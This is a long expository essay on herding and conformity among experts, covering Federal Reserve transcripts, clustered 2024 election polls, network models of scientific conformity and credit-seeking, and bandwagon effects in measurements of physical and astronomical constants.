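The newer members' behavior changed differently in the two parts of the meeting. In the first part, members described the state of the economy after weeks of preparation, and Greenspan said little. The newer members began to use more numbers and cover more topics there, relative to their experienced colleagues. In the second part, Greenspan opened by saying what he thought the policy should be, and the others responded. There the newer members spoke up less, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language.

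Newer members thus seem to have prepared more thoroughly for the first discussion and conformed more in the second, much as Tetlock's participants responded differently to audiences with unknown and known views. To see which effect mattered more, Hansen and colleagues measured how far each member's choice of topics influenced what other members later discussed. Newer members became more influential after 1993, especially over Greenspan, and Hansen and colleagues conclude that better preparation did at least as much good as conformity did harm. The measure supports this conclusion only in part, because it shows that other members took up the newer members' topics but doesn't show whether the committee made better decisions or heard the objections that newer members might have raised.

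The transcripts also can't show what anyone privately thought. Calomiris (2020) argues that potentially embarrassing disagreements moved outside the meeting, citing the votes as evidence. Seven of the committee's members are governors, who work in Washington alongside the chairman, and the other twelve are presidents of regional banks. From 1957 to 2013 the governors cast 208 dissenting votes and the presidents 241. But from 1994 to 2013 the presidents cast 72 and the governors only 4, or one every five years, down from more than five a year before 1994.

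The timing fits the publication of transcripts, although other things may have changed in those twenty years. If the governors were arguing with Greenspan in his office instead, the committee may have lost less information than it appears from the public record. Private meetings probably don't explain why the newer members spoke differently, since Hansen and colleagues found stronger effects among the presidents alone, who had fewer chances to talk to the chairman informally.

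### Polls that agree too closely

Researchers can look for herding in opinion polls without knowing anyone's motives or career, because chance alone should make polls differ. If a pollster questions 1,000 randomly chosen voters in an exactly tied state, one candidate will usually lead in the sample by luck. That lead should be under 2.5 percentage points only about 57% of the time.

Before the 2024 American presidential election, the forecaster Nate Silver counted 249 polls in the closest states and found that 193 of them, or 78%, put Donald Trump and Kamala Harris within 2.5 points of each other. In Wisconsin, 92% of the polls did. He calculated that even if all these states were tied, the odds against so many close results were about 9.5 trillion to one. The New York Sun's *Flood of Polls Show Tied Race in Critical Pennsylvania* (2024) quotes his conclusion that "everyone's herding". It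 also quotes the economist Lionel Page, who said that pollsters hedge by moving their estimates towards the average of other polls, so that average contains less information than people suppose.

Silver's calculation shows that the results were not independent random samples, but it doesn't show that pollsters copied one another. Political Wire's *There Should Be a Broader Range of Poll Results* (2024) quotes Josh Clinton and John Lapinski, who said that some pollsters may have been looking at other people's results, or that many may have been adjusting their data so similarly that the results bunched together. Wang (2024), in *Herding, or judgment?*, thought the accusations of herding were overblown, because reweighting a sample can look just like herding.

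Reweighting a poll by past vote can greatly reduce its random error. Suppose a pollster adjusts her sample so that supporters of each party at the last election appear in the right proportions, and 95% of them are voting for the same party again. Most of the random error in a sample comes from reaching too many people from one side, and the adjustment removes that part. In a state that was tied last time and is tied now, a sample of 1,000 would then show a lead of less than 2.5 points about 93% of the time, almost exactly what Silver found in Wisconsin. The true effect would be smaller, because real pollsters have to cope with new voters and people who misremember how they voted, but Silver got his odds of trillions to one only by ignoring it.

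Comparisons between elections don't establish whether pollsters have become more timid either. The commentator Hanania (2024) reports in *Are the Polls Too Close to Be Trusted* that national polls ranged over 18 points in 2016 and 12 in 2020, while in 2024 all but one fell between a two-point lead for Trump and a four-point lead for Harris. Pollsters may instead have changed their methods, and the range also depends on how many polls he counted and how many people each one surveyed.

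The two explanations overlap. A pollster has to choose among several defensible ways to weight her data, and if she sees the results before choosing, she can pick the one that gives a respectable answer without inventing anything. Physicists face a similar temptation when they choose which corrections to make to a measurement. A better test would have pollsters publish their weighting rules before they question anyone. If the results still bunched together, the shared methods would be responsible. If they spread out, the pollsters had probably been adjusting their work to match other polls.

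Whether the pollsters copied one another or used the same weights, their polls could all be wrong in the same direction. Clinton and Lapinski warned that one candidate might sweep the closest states despite the even polls, and Trump won all seven. A small error common to all the polls would produce such a sweep.

Pollsters learn within days or weeks of a poll whether they were right, much sooner than most scientists do. But as in the volcano example, prompt feedback may not be enough to make an expert report what she found. A pollster who finds a nine-point lead where everyone else finds a tie has good reason to think her sample is odd, and the coming election gives her another reason not to publish the poll.

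## What happens to a community's theories when its members seek approval or credit?

An expert who hides a contrary result deprives her colleagues of it, but whether the whole field goes wrong depends on what everyone else is doing. Because nobody can rerun the history of a science with less ambitious scientists, philosophers and economists build models of scientific communities. O'Connor (2023), in *Modelling Scientific Communities*, recommends such models for group processes that are hard to study by observation alone. In most of these models, a wish to act like one's colleagues makes a community less likely to find the truth, though a wish for credit can make it more likely.

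### Copying one's neighbours

In *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, Weatherall and O'Connor (2023) simulated scientists who repeatedly choose between two actions. In their main example, one action succeeds 55% of the time and the other 50%, and the scientists don't know which is which. The actions could be two medical treatments or, in Ana's field, an old and a new way of cleaning ash before dating it.

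Each scientist starts with a small, random record of successes and failures for each method. If Ana's record for the new method is 3 successes and 2 failures, she expects it to work 60% of the time. In each round, she tries the method she prefers a few times and adds the results to her record. If she tries the new method five times and it works four times, her record becomes 7 successes and 3 failures, and her estimate rises to 70%. For this kind of problem, Bayes' rule requires only adding up successes and failures. She also adds the results of her neighbours, the colleagues she is linked to in the network, and everyone reports their results honestly.

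Weatherall and O'Connor then gave the scientists a reason to conform. Each one chooses the action with the higher value of

expected success rate + k × (neighbours who did the same last time − neighbours who did the other),

where k measures how much she cares about matching her colleagues. Suppose Ana puts the old method at 50% and the new one at 70%, and that three of her four neighbours used the old one. If k is 0.01, the old method is worth 0.5 + 0.02 = 0.52 to her and the new one 0.7 − 0.02 = 0.68, so she uses the new one. If k is 0.1, the old method is worth 0.7 and the new one 0.5, and she goes back to the old one.

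Ana still thinks the new method is better, but she no longer tries it, so she and her neighbours get no more results from her. If everyone does this, the results stop altogether, and colleagues who happened to start with a low opinion of the new method never learn that they are wrong.

In networks of ten scientists with randomly placed links, the simulated community settled on the better action 96% of the time when k was zero or very small (0.0005). When k was 0.1, it settled on the better action in only 55% of runs and the worse one in 44%, and it stayed divided in 1%. Everyone acted the same way in 99% of these runs, but they all believed that action was the right one in only about 16%.

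The fall from 96% to 55% is roughly the difference between scientists who ignore their colleagues' choices and scientists who care about little else, because the two values of k are close to opposite extremes. The true success rates differ by only 0.05. When k is 0.1, a majority of one neighbour changes the comparison between the rates by 0.2, so even a scientist who knew the exact rates would follow the majority. When k is 0.0005, nine unanimous neighbours change it by only 0.009.

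Weatherall and O'Connor explain that a group whose members care only about matching one another will settle on either action by chance, and so will choose the better one about half the time. With more options, a choice made by chance is less likely to be the best one. When k was 0.5, the community found the best of three actions 34% of the time, the best of four 25% and the best of five 19%. Without conformity, it found the best of five more than 88% of the time.

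### Handwashing and smallpox

In 1847 the physician Ignaz Semmelweis made the student doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands. About 10% of the clinic's patients had been dying of childbed fever. The death rate then fell sharply, but other doctors rejected the practice. English physicians had earlier resisted variolation, a way of preventing smallpox by deliberately causing a mild infection. Lady Mary Wortley Montagu had seen the procedure in Turkey, and her physician, Charles Maitland, had overseen it on her son. Maitland knew that it worked, but he still hesitated to perform it in front of his British colleagues.

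Variolation spread quickly among the nobility after Princess Caroline chose it for two of her daughters in 1722. Weatherall and O'Connor suggest that the stakes help explain the contrast with handwashing. Smallpox was spreading through London and threatened people's own children, while a doctor who didn't wash his hands was in no danger himself. In the simulations, too, conformity does less harm when one action is much better than the other. This resembles Joshi's condition that people are most likely to hold socially adaptive beliefs when being wrong does them almost no harm.

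The history can't show that conformity led doctors to reject handwashing. As Weatherall and O'Connor acknowledge, the practice did not fit the theories of disease that doctors held at the time. Doctors may have been so sure it was useless that Semmelweis's figures didn't persuade them, in which case they would have rejected it even without pressure to conform.

### Who is linked to whom

The shape of the network makes little difference when k is very small, but a large difference when k is 0.1. Ten scientists in a ring, each linked to two others, settled on the better action 87% of the time. When Weatherall and O'Connor arranged them as a wheel, a ring with one scientist in the middle linked to everybody, the scientists settled on it 57% of the time.

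In a ring network, a scientist at the border between the two methods has one neighbour using each. The pressures to conform cancel out, so she can follow the evidence, and the better method gradually spreads. In a wheel network, the scientist in the middle has the most neighbours to please, and everyone else sees and copies what she does.

Weatherall and O'Connor also tried two tightly connected groups with a single link between them. When k was large, the groups settled on different methods in a quarter to a half of runs. The one scientist in the mistaken group who is linked to the other group learns that its method is better. But she keeps using her own group's method, so her colleagues never see the results that convinced her.

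Scientists can undo some of this damage by occasionally acting independently. In another version, they sometimes ignored their colleagues for a round and did what they thought best. When they did this often enough, communities were increasingly likely to form accurate beliefs. Strong conformity could then help in networks where everyone was linked to everyone else, because it kept the group from agreeing too early because of a few misleading results.

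### Hearing opinions instead of data

Conformity can also be useful when colleagues can't see one another's evidence. If three geologists each have an independent 70% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 78% of the time, so a geologist who disagrees with the other two has reason to switch. The philosopher Kevin Zollman found this benefit in a 2010 model in which each person receives one private clue and then adopts the majority opinion among their neighbours. Weatherall and O'Connor reply that scientists who can share their data don't need to pool it by copying each other's conclusions.

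In many disputes, though, people hear opinions but never see the data. Mohseni and Williams (2019), in *Truth and Conformity on Networks*, modelled public debates of this kind, such as the choice between two political candidates. In each round, one person receives some private evidence and then publicly endorses one of two answers. She weighs saying what she believes against agreeing with her neighbours, and the balance varies from person to person.

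Suppose Ana gives a weight of 0.6 to honesty and is 70% confident in the later eruption, while all her neighbours have endorsed the old date. Endorsing the later eruption is worth 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 to her. Endorsing the old date is worth 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.58, so she endorses the old date. She would need to be more than 83% confident in the later eruption to contradict them. If her neighbours were evenly divided, she would endorse whichever date she thought more likely.

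Her listeners know how people make such choices, but not how much she values honesty. If she contradicts all her neighbours, they infer that her evidence is strong and change their own views a good deal. But few people contradict all their neighbours, so Mohseni and Williams find that statements are most informative on average when the speaker's neighbours are evenly split. When nearly everyone agrees, a ring is the most informative of the networks they compare, because one dissenter gives each of her two neighbours a divided audience. The worst is a star, because everyone else's only neighbour is the person at the centre, so nobody on the edge can have a divided audience.

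Mohseni and Williams prove that the community in their model eventually reaches the truth whatever the shape of its network, while Weatherall and O'Connor's can stay wrong indefinitely. This is partly because people in Mohseni and Williams's model keep receiving evidence about the question whatever they say in public. Mohseni and Williams also assume that very strong evidence sometimes turns up and that some people care almost entirely about honesty. In Weatherall and O'Connor's model, a scientist who conforms stops producing evidence about the alternative. Social pressure therefore seems to do more lasting damage when it changes which experiments people run than when it only changes what they say. Even so, Mohseni and Williams's community could take a very long time to reach the truth, since their proof puts no limit on how long this takes.

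### Choosing one's successors

A false theory can also survive among scientists who never hide a result or copy a colleague. *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences* (Akerlof and Michaillat, 2018) models a field with two rival schools, one with a better theory than the other. Scientists with tenure (a permanent job) train students in their own school's theory, and nobody ever changes sides. A randomly chosen tenured scientist then decides whether each student gets tenure.

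The better theory helps its followers do better work, so an unbiased judge would reject fewer of them. Akerlof and Michaillat define a science's "power" as the probability that an unbiased judge rejects a follower of the worse theory. Power is low when the evidence can't distinguish good theories from bad ones, or when judges ignore it.

Suppose the eruption really was later, and that unbiased judges would reject 40% of the students in Ana's school and 50% of those in the school that defends the old date. Now suppose that judges from both schools are biased, so that they reject a fifth fewer of their own school's students and a fifth more of the other school's. Judges from Ana's school then reject 32% of its students and 60% of the other school's. Judges from the other school reject 40% of its students and 48% of those from Ana's.

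If Ana's school holds a tenth of the tenured jobs, her students will usually face a judge from the other school. Their chance of tenure is 0.1 × 68% + 0.9 × 52% = 53.6%. The other school's students have a chance of 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 60% = 58%, although their work is worse on average. The mistaken school therefore grows faster until it has nearly all the jobs. If the schools had started out equal in size, Ana's students would have had a 60% chance of tenure and the other school's students 50%, and her school would have taken over instead.

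The share of jobs that the better school needs at the start is

½ × [1 − (1 − (α + β)) / ((α + β) × ε)],

where α is the proportion of the better school's students that unbiased judges reject (0.4), β is the proportion of the worse school's students that they accept (0.5), and ε is the bias (0.2). With these numbers, the answer is 22%. If the bias were a tenth instead of a fifth, the better theory would win however few people held it at first. Better evidence has the same effect. If a new instrument led unbiased judges to reject 60% of the old-date students, Ana's school would win even with a bias of one fifth.

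Without bias, weak evidence only slows the better theory down, as the economist Milton Friedman had argued. Akerlof and Michaillat showed that weak evidence combined with a modest bias can stop it entirely.

Several historical cases show how slowly a community can give up an accepted theory or practice. Few astronomers accepted Copernicus's theory that the earth goes round the sun until Galileo's telescopes produced observations that were hard to reconcile with the old theory. In the 1830s, the French physician Pierre Louis compared pneumonia patients who were bled early with those whose doctors had waited. The death rate was 76% higher among those bled early, but a leading medical textbook still recommended some bloodletting in 1942. In 1961, the surgeon George Crile published figures suggesting that radical mastectomy, a debilitating operation for breast cancer, saved no more lives than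 milder operations. Radical mastectomy still made up 86% of surgical treatments for the disease in 1968, and a large trial confirmed his finding only in 1981.

Akerlof and Michaillat chose these cases knowing how they had ended, and they don't estimate the bias in any of them. In the medical cases, they blame the standards for promotion, since trainee surgeons qualified by performing the accepted operation well. They also cite a historian who found that nineteenth-century doctors objected to treating their own patients according to other people's statistics. Those doctors may simply have had a mistaken view of what counts as good evidence. A judge in the model could also be sincere, because someone who thinks a theory is false will naturally think less of work based on it.

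### Ten geologists and two methods

A scientist who wants approval gains when more of her colleagues do what she does, but one who wants credit for a discovery may lose, because she has more competitors. Some philosophers have concluded that the desire for credit spreads scientists across rival theories and so helps a community avoid putting all its effort into one.

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, argued for this view. *Research Motivations and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, an essay about his paper, quotes his example of chemists in 1787 choosing between the phlogiston theory of burning and Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry. Suppose the evidence favoured phlogiston by 0.51 to 0.49 until noon on 23 April, when an experiment by Lavoisier reversed the figures. Every rational chemist would have believed in phlogiston that morning and switched to Lavoisier's theory soon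 after noon. If chemists worked only on the theory they believed, nobody would have been developing the new chemistry before noon.

Suppose ten geologists want to settle the date of the eruption. They could date crystals in the ash, a method with an 80% chance of being workable, or mud from a nearby lake, which has a 40% chance. If a method is workable, each person who tries it has an even chance of getting an answer. The chance that n people succeed with crystals is then

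0.8 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ),

and the formula for mud is the same with 0.4 in place of 0.8. The table assumes that the two methods succeed or fail independently and that those using a successful method have equal chances of getting the credit.

| Geologists on crystals and mud | Chance that someone succeeds | Expected credit for each person on crystals | Expected credit for each person on mud |
|---|---|---|---|
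| 10 and 0 | 79.9% | 8.0% | – |
| 9 and 1 | 83.9% | 8.9% | 20.0% |
| 8 and 2 | 85.8% | 10.0% | 15.0% |
| 7 and 3 | 86.6% | 11.3% | 11.7% |
| 6 and 4 | 86.7% | 13.1% | 9.4% |

If all ten want to use the method most likely to work, they choose crystals, and the field has a 79.9% chance of success. If they want credit, one of them will switch to mud, because that raises her expected credit from 8% to 20%. Two more will follow. A fourth would lower her expected credit from 11.3% to 9.4% by switching, so she stays with crystals. The field ends up with seven people on crystals and three on mud, which is almost the best possible division, although none of them was trying to help the field.

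The philosopher Michael Strevens examined a stricter system, the priority rule, under which only the first to make a discovery gets credit. He defended it by arguing that a second discovery of the same thing adds little of value. Suppose that if both methods work, each is equally likely to produce the answer first. Three people on mud would then each expect 7.0% of the credit and could get 8.5% by moving to crystals. One of them moves, leaving eight on crystals and two on mud. The priority rule favours the more promising method because the less promising one may succeed and still come second. In this example it slightly lowers the field's chance of success, from 86.6% to 85.8%. But if each geologist had only a 17% chance of getting a workable method to produce an answer, the priority rule would do slightly better than the more generous system.

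Credit-seekers do better in this example partly because it defines the ten truth-seekers as each wanting to use the most promising method. If they had instead wanted *somebody* to find the answer, one of them would have seen that switching to mud raised the field's chances by 4 points, and others would have followed until six were on crystals and four on mud. So people who care about the field's success can do slightly better than people who want credit, but the desire for credit has the advantage of not requiring them to be so public-spirited.

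Credit also fails to spread people out if a method needs a large team. If the mud method needed at least four people to have any chance of working, nobody would gain by switching alone, and all ten would stay with crystals. The desire for approval can have the same effect. The first person to switch gains 12 percentage points of expected credit, so if her colleagues' disapproval bothers her more than that, she won't switch. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that a good division of labour depends on institutions inside and outside science as well as on an invisible hand. In the example, a funding agency could pay four people to work on mud.

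### Credit, truth or both

Wanting credit also affects how hard people work. If all ten geologists are dating crystals, the tenth adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the field's chance of success. If she only wants to know the answer, she may as well wait for the others to find it. But she can expect 8% of the credit if she takes part, so wanting credit keeps her working.

Zollman built an economic model to test both supposed benefits. According to the summary of a talk he gave about it, *The Credit Economy and the Economic Rationality of Science* (2016), the desire for credit may make scientists work harder but may also lead them to divide their effort badly between competing research programmes. The version he published in 2018 compares scientists who care only about truth, only about credit, or about both. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, those who care about both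 are the most rational in many, though not all, situations.

Zollman's conclusion is more cautious than Kitcher's, and the example of the ten geologists supports some caution. The geologists' success depended on everybody knowing how likely each method was to work and how many colleagues were using it. If they all overrated crystals, the desire for credit would spread them across the methods less than it should.

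### Pursuing a theory without believing it

The three geologists working on lake mud think there is a 60% chance that their method can't work at all. They are sensible to pursue it anyway, but they would be wrong to believe that it will probably succeed. Everett (2001), in *The Rationality of Science and the Rationality of Faith*, argues that most scientists with new theories are in a similar position, because they usually lack justification for believing their own ideas, although other people benefit when they pursue those ideas.

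Ana had reason to defer when the odds were 99 to 1 against her, and Everett extends this argument to scientists who disagree with their whole field. Such a scientist needs a reason to think that she is the better judge, and most have none. Finding her own argument convincing isn't enough, because mistaken people also find theirs convincing.

Everett accepts the awkward consequence that Galileo probably did not have enough reason to prefer his own judgement to that of the church authorities. Galileo's opponents had access to telescopes too and never seriously denied what he saw through his, but they disagreed with him about what it meant. Everett admits in a footnote that he has simplified the history, since Galileo had allies and his opponents were far from unanimous.

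A community whose members all deferred would never learn anything new. Scientists who refuse to defer will usually be wrong, but if one of many is right, everybody else can adopt her theory once the evidence supports it. Everett calls this "epistemic altruism" because scientists who convince themselves of new theories give up, intentionally or not, some of their own chance of being right and improve what other people will know. He thinks the sacrifice is avoidable, since a scientist can work hard on an idea without believing it, and he admires physicists who do this.

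Scientists who want credit have a reason to pursue unlikely theories even if they don't believe them. But it may be difficult to argue for a theory for a whole career without coming to believe it, since even debaters who were assigned a side at random partly persuaded themselves.

Everett's case for deference also depends on how a field came to agree. In Weatherall and O'Connor's simulations with k at 0.1, all ten scientists nearly always chose the same action, but it was the better one only 55% of the time, so an outsider who trusted their unanimity would have done little better than chance.

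### Numbers that nobody has measured

Several of these results depend on quantities that researchers chose for convenience. Weatherall and O'Connor tried values of k from 0 to 20, but they don't indicate which value describes hormone researchers or volcano specialists. They say that many of their findings change with the settings, and they are most confident in the general finding that conformity does harm. They present the others, such as the lasting split between two groups, as things that could happen in real science.

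Akerlof and Michaillat cite studies of hiring and peer review as evidence that scientists favour their own school. To apply their model to a particular field, researchers would have to measure this bias precisely, because in the example with Ana's students a bias of one tenth was harmless and a bias of one fifth could be fatal to the better theory. They would also need to know how often unbiased judges would reject each school's students, which is hard to observe during the dispute because nobody yet knows which theory is better.

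Credit is also hard to measure. The philosopher Carole Lee points out that the models assign an exact amount of credit to each thing a scientist might do. Strevens treats credit as all or nothing, while Zollman allows degrees. Lee thinks a realistic theory would have to reflect how status systems vary among scholarly communities. Hessels and colleagues interviewed Dutch research groups and found that different activities earned recognition in different fields, which supports her view.

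An experiment that Weatherall and O'Connor cite suggests that k may not be a fixed number. Robert Baron and his colleagues gave people a task like Asch's, telling some of them that it was important and offering them money for correct answers. These people conformed less than the others on easy versions of the task but more on hard ones, presumably because they were unsure and thought the group might know better. An estimate of k based on how often scientists follow their colleagues on a difficult question would therefore include sensible deference as well as the desire for approval.

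## Do published measurements cluster around the accepted value?

Physicists and astronomers publish an estimate of the likely error with each measurement, so readers can check whether the results agree more closely than chance should allow, as Nate Silver did with election polls. Unusually close agreement may be partly an effect of scientists wanting to agree with one another, though nobody has measured how much they care about this.

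### How closely should results agree?

The usual estimate of a measurement's uncertainty is its standard error. If errors follow a bell curve, a result has a 68% chance of falling within one standard error of the true value and a 38% chance of falling within half of one. Suppose a volcano erupted a million years ago and twenty laboratories date it independently, each with a standard error of 100,000 years. About 14 should get dates between 900,000 and 1.1 million years, and about six should get dates outside that range. The chance that all twenty dates fall inside it is about 1 in 2,000.

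If the accepted date is wrong, even fewer results should agree with it. If the true date is 900,000 years, for example, only 48% of the laboratories should get a result within one standard error of the accepted million years.

Physicists speak of a bandwagon effect when published values agree with the accepted value more closely than their stated errors would predict. This pattern could have several causes, not only the conformity that the name suggests. The researchers may have overstated their errors, relied on the same data, left contrary results unpublished, or stopped looking for mistakes once their results looked right.

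### The speed of light

In 1929 the physicist Albert Michelson began measuring the speed of light in California. He died early in the experiment, and his collaborators Pease and Pearson published the result in 1935, after almost 3,000 observations. The philosopher Isaac (2022), in *Escape from Zanzibar*, lists later measurements by other physicists. The last column of the table compares each result with the modern value of 299,792.458 kilometres per second.

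| Measurement | Result (km/s) | Standard error | Distance from modern value, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michelson, Pease and Pearson, 1935 | 299,774 | 6 | 3.1 |
| Anderson, 1937 | 299,771 | 15 | 1.4 |
| Hüttel, 1940 | 299,771 | 10 | 2.1 |
| Anderson, 1941 | 299,776 | 14 | 1.2 |
| Essen, 1947 | 299,793 | 9 | 0.1 |
| Bergstrand, 1949 | 299,796 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Aslakson, 1949 | 299,792.4 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
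| Bergstrand, 1950 | 299,792.7 | 0.25 | 1.0 |

The four results from 1935 to 1941 were all too low, by 16 to 21 km/s. Taken singly, most of them were not badly wrong by their own stated errors. The odd thing is how well they agreed with one another. If they had been independent, with correctly stated errors, they would have agreed this closely only about 1% of the time. (Anderson made two of them, so they weren't entirely independent.)

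The physicist Raymond Birge combined the available measurements of the speed of light in 1942 and recommended 299,776 km/s, with an error of 4 km/s. Later values were about four standard errors higher. Looking back in 1957, he counted eight results by six investigators using four methods, and found that they agreed about twice as well as they should have. His explanation was that new apparatus usually gives answers far from the accepted value at first, and the investigator looks for faults only until the answer comes close.

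Birge divided Pease and Pearson's observations into good and bad ones, and calculated the error of 6 from the good ones alone. The spread of all the observations gives an error of about 13, which puts the modern value less than one and a half standard errors away. The 1935 result therefore looks so wrong partly because Birge understated its error. But if the error was larger, the four results should have differed more, which makes their agreement harder to explain.

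The correction came partly from people who used radar to measure distances. British engineers who guided bombers by radar during the war found that the official speed of light gave them consistently wrong distances. Carl Aslakson found the same discrepancy when he compared American radar measurements with ground surveys. He checked his equipment and calculations for faults, and recalculated the speed of light only as a last resort. Mary Jane Camplair's independent analysis for the Army Map Service had already implied a value of 299,792.3 km/s. Like the pre-war physicists, Aslakson distrusted his own result at first, but he could compare it with surveyed distances that didn't depend on his radar.

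### Other constants

*Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 2002, first published in 1986) examined the record for physical constants more widely. According to Jeng, in *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*, Henrion and Fischhoff's graph for the speed of light shows results gathering around one value for years and then jumping to another, often by many standard errors. For nearly all the other constants they studied, the results were more scattered than the stated errors implied, so physicists had usually been too confident.

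The exception was the ratio between the theoretical definition of the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, and the standard ohm kept by an American government laboratory. Perfect calibration would make the ratio exactly one. The results were so close to one that, given their stated errors, such close agreement would be expected only once in 200 times. Henrion and Fischhoff looked at several constants, so one unlikely result is less surprising than it sounds. But it occurred in the one case where experimenters knew beforehand what they ought to get.

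Overconfidence and bandwagons can also occur together, when results agree with each other but are all wrong. Before 1973, six measurements of a quantity that describes a slight asymmetry between matter and antimatter agreed reasonably well. More accurate measurements since then have differed from the earlier average by about seven standard deviations, and Henrion and Fischhoff report that nobody could find anything in the experimental procedures to explain the difference.

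Such a jump doesn't prove that anyone was conforming. *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) points out that when the accepted values of four quantities shifted dramatically, accuracy also improved greatly. Physicists had probably switched to a new technique. If everyone had been using the old one, a flaw in it could have biased all their results in the same direction, even if nobody wished to agree.

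*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016), a much larger survey, compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. In physics, measurements of the same quantity were more likely to agree if they were published at about the same time, but medical results showed no such pattern. Bailey concludes that physicists' expectations or their shared methods bias the results, though his data can't distinguish between these causes.

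His survey also includes comparisons in which many laboratories measure the same thing, such as a sample of unknown age, without knowing the expected answer or each other's results. In these comparisons, 12% of pairs disagreed by more than five standard errors, compared with 2 to 3% in nuclear and particle physics. Knowing the accepted answer may draw results together, which would explain the difference. But many of these laboratories were measuring things that may be hard to measure, such as the mercury in salmon. Six experienced national laboratories also didn't know the answer when they compared their measurements of physical standards such as length and mass, yet extreme disagreements among them were much rarer.

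### The distance to a neighbouring galaxy

The Large Magellanic Cloud is a small nearby galaxy, and astronomers use its distance to work out how far away other galaxies are. They express the distance in magnitudes, where a difference of 0.1 is about 5% of the distance. Before 2001, published values ranged from about 18.1 to 18.8 magnitudes (136,000 to 188,000 light years), a spread much larger than the stated errors. Then the Hubble Space Telescope's Key Project, a large programme to measure the expansion of the universe, settled on 18.50 with an error of 0.10, and the figure became famous.

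The astronomer Schaefer (2007), in *A Problem with the Clustering of Recent Measures of the Distance*, collected 31 new values published after 2002. Of these, 27 (87%) lay within one standard error of 18.50, where he expected 68%, and 21 (68%) lay within half a standard error, where he expected 38%. If the error estimates were correct and the results unbiased, the probability of so large a mismatch would be 0.0023 by a standard test.

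Schaefer thought the change came too suddenly for better methods to explain it. The main improvements in data had arrived well before 2000, but the scatter shrank sharply around 2002, soon after the publicity for the Key Project. He also looked at the Small Magellanic Cloud, whose distance astronomers measure in much the same ways. The Key Project hadn't given a value for it, so there was no famous figure to match, and he found no clustering. Only five of his Small Cloud papers appeared after 2002, but at least three of them differed from the usual value by about 1.2 standard errors or more, while only 3 of the 31 Large Cloud papers differed from 18.50 by that much.

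Schaefer considered whether the measurements clustered because astronomers had started to overstate their error bars. They would have had to double them on average, just after a period in which they had badly understated them. Schaefer found this hard to believe because researchers take pride in small error bars. But a wide error bar does appeal to a researcher worried about her reputation, because it makes her harder to prove wrong.

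Unpublished results do not fully explain the clustering either. If the 27 results within one standard error of 18.50 were 68% of all those obtained, about 12 or 13 should have fallen outside that range, but only four were published. Astronomers would have had to abandon about two-thirds of their discordant results. Even then, only about 15 of the 27 should have been within half a standard error, but 21 were. Results seem to have moved towards 18.50, unless the reported errors were too large or the papers had more in common than Schaefer realised.

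Schaefer checked the papers for shared data and judged 29 of the 31 to be completely independent. De Grijs, Wicker and Bono (2014) reached a different conclusion in *Clustering of Local Group distances*, a reanalysis using 233 distances published between 1990 and 2013. They found that measurements claimed to be independent often relied on overlapping samples of stars, similar methods of analysis and the same formulas for converting brightness into distance. Schaefer's test requires independent values with the same distribution of errors, and they argue that these distances meet neither condition. They think strong publication bias, meaning a preference for publishing results that fit the norm, is unlikely to be the main cause of the clustering.

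Their objection means that Schaefer's figure of 0.0023 exaggerates the evidence, but it explains the timing less well. Schaefer had already pointed out that astronomers also shared methods in the 1990s, when their results disagreed widely. De Grijs and colleagues answer that conditions before and after 2001 weren't comparable. They also note that 182 of the 233 distances were given with only statistical error estimates, which leave out mistakes of method. Leaving those out should have made the results look too scattered, so their explanation works only if most of the mistakes were shared. They accept that publication bias had affected earlier results, when astronomers were split into camps favouring a short or a long distance.

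The two sides recommend nearly the same distance and error. Schaefer recommended 18.50 with an error of about 0.10, and de Grijs and colleagues recommend 18.49 with an error of 0.09. A 2004 review had averaged 14 recent results and put the error at only 0.02. Whether those astronomers had copied each other's answers or formulas, their papers provided much less evidence than the same number of independent measurements would have. The accepted distance seems to have been about right.

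### Dark energy

Croft and Dailey (2011), in *On the measurement of cosmological parameters*, extended the check to 637 measurements of 12 properties of the universe, published from 1990 to 2010. They took their reference values mainly from a satellite that mapped the radiation left over from the early universe. Before 2000, cosmologists had understated their errors by a factor of about two on average. After that, their error estimates were about right overall.

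The density of dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion of the universe, was an exception. Of 28 measurements published since 2003, only two lay more than one standard error from the reference value, where about nine should have. If the measurements were independent, the probability of two or fewer would be

0.683²⁸ + 28 × 0.317 × 0.683²⁷ + 378 × 0.317² × 0.683²⁶ ≈ 0.002,

or about 0.2%. One of the two exceptions was four standard errors away, so at least one team was willing to publish a very discordant result.

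The main weakness is again that the measurements may not be independent. The 28 measurements came from only about 11 groups, some of which may have analysed the same data. If each group contributed one independent result, and one of the 11 was more than a standard error out, the probability of so few being that far out rises to about 9%. If two were, it is 27%. Many later papers probably also used the satellite's earlier findings in their calculations, which is a legitimate way to improve an estimate but guarantees some agreement with the satellite. Croft and Dailey couldn't trace these connections. They had also examined 12 properties, and even with independent measurements, the chance that at least one would look this odd by luck is nearly 3%.

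Cautious cosmologists may also have overestimated the systematic errors in their experiments. Croft and Dailey suspect this for measurements based on supernovae, although ignoring the stated systematic errors made little difference to the dark-energy result. They offer the possibility of bias as a warning, and the evidence doesn't support much more than that.

### Stopping when the answer looks right

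Birge's explanation doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. Suppose Ana's first calculation gives 600,000 years. She looks for mistakes and finds two real ones, and correcting them raises the date to 800,000 and then to the accepted million. She stops there and publishes, without finding two more mistakes whose correction would have lowered the date to 700,000. Every correction she made was right, but her result matches the accepted date only because she stopped looking when she did.

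She was right to be suspicious of her first result, but she wrongly assumed that a result that agrees with the accepted date contains no mistakes. Readers who treat her paper as new evidence for the accepted date will also be misled, because she used that date to decide when her work was finished.

Jeng gives an example from an early experiment on the pressure of light. The physicists Nichols and Hull reported that their measurements agreed with theory to within 1%. Other physicists later found that they had used the wrong kind of logarithm in places and confused some units, and that the corrected result differed from theory by 10%. Jeng suspects that Nichols and Hull would have checked their arithmetic more carefully if the mistakes had made the agreement worse.

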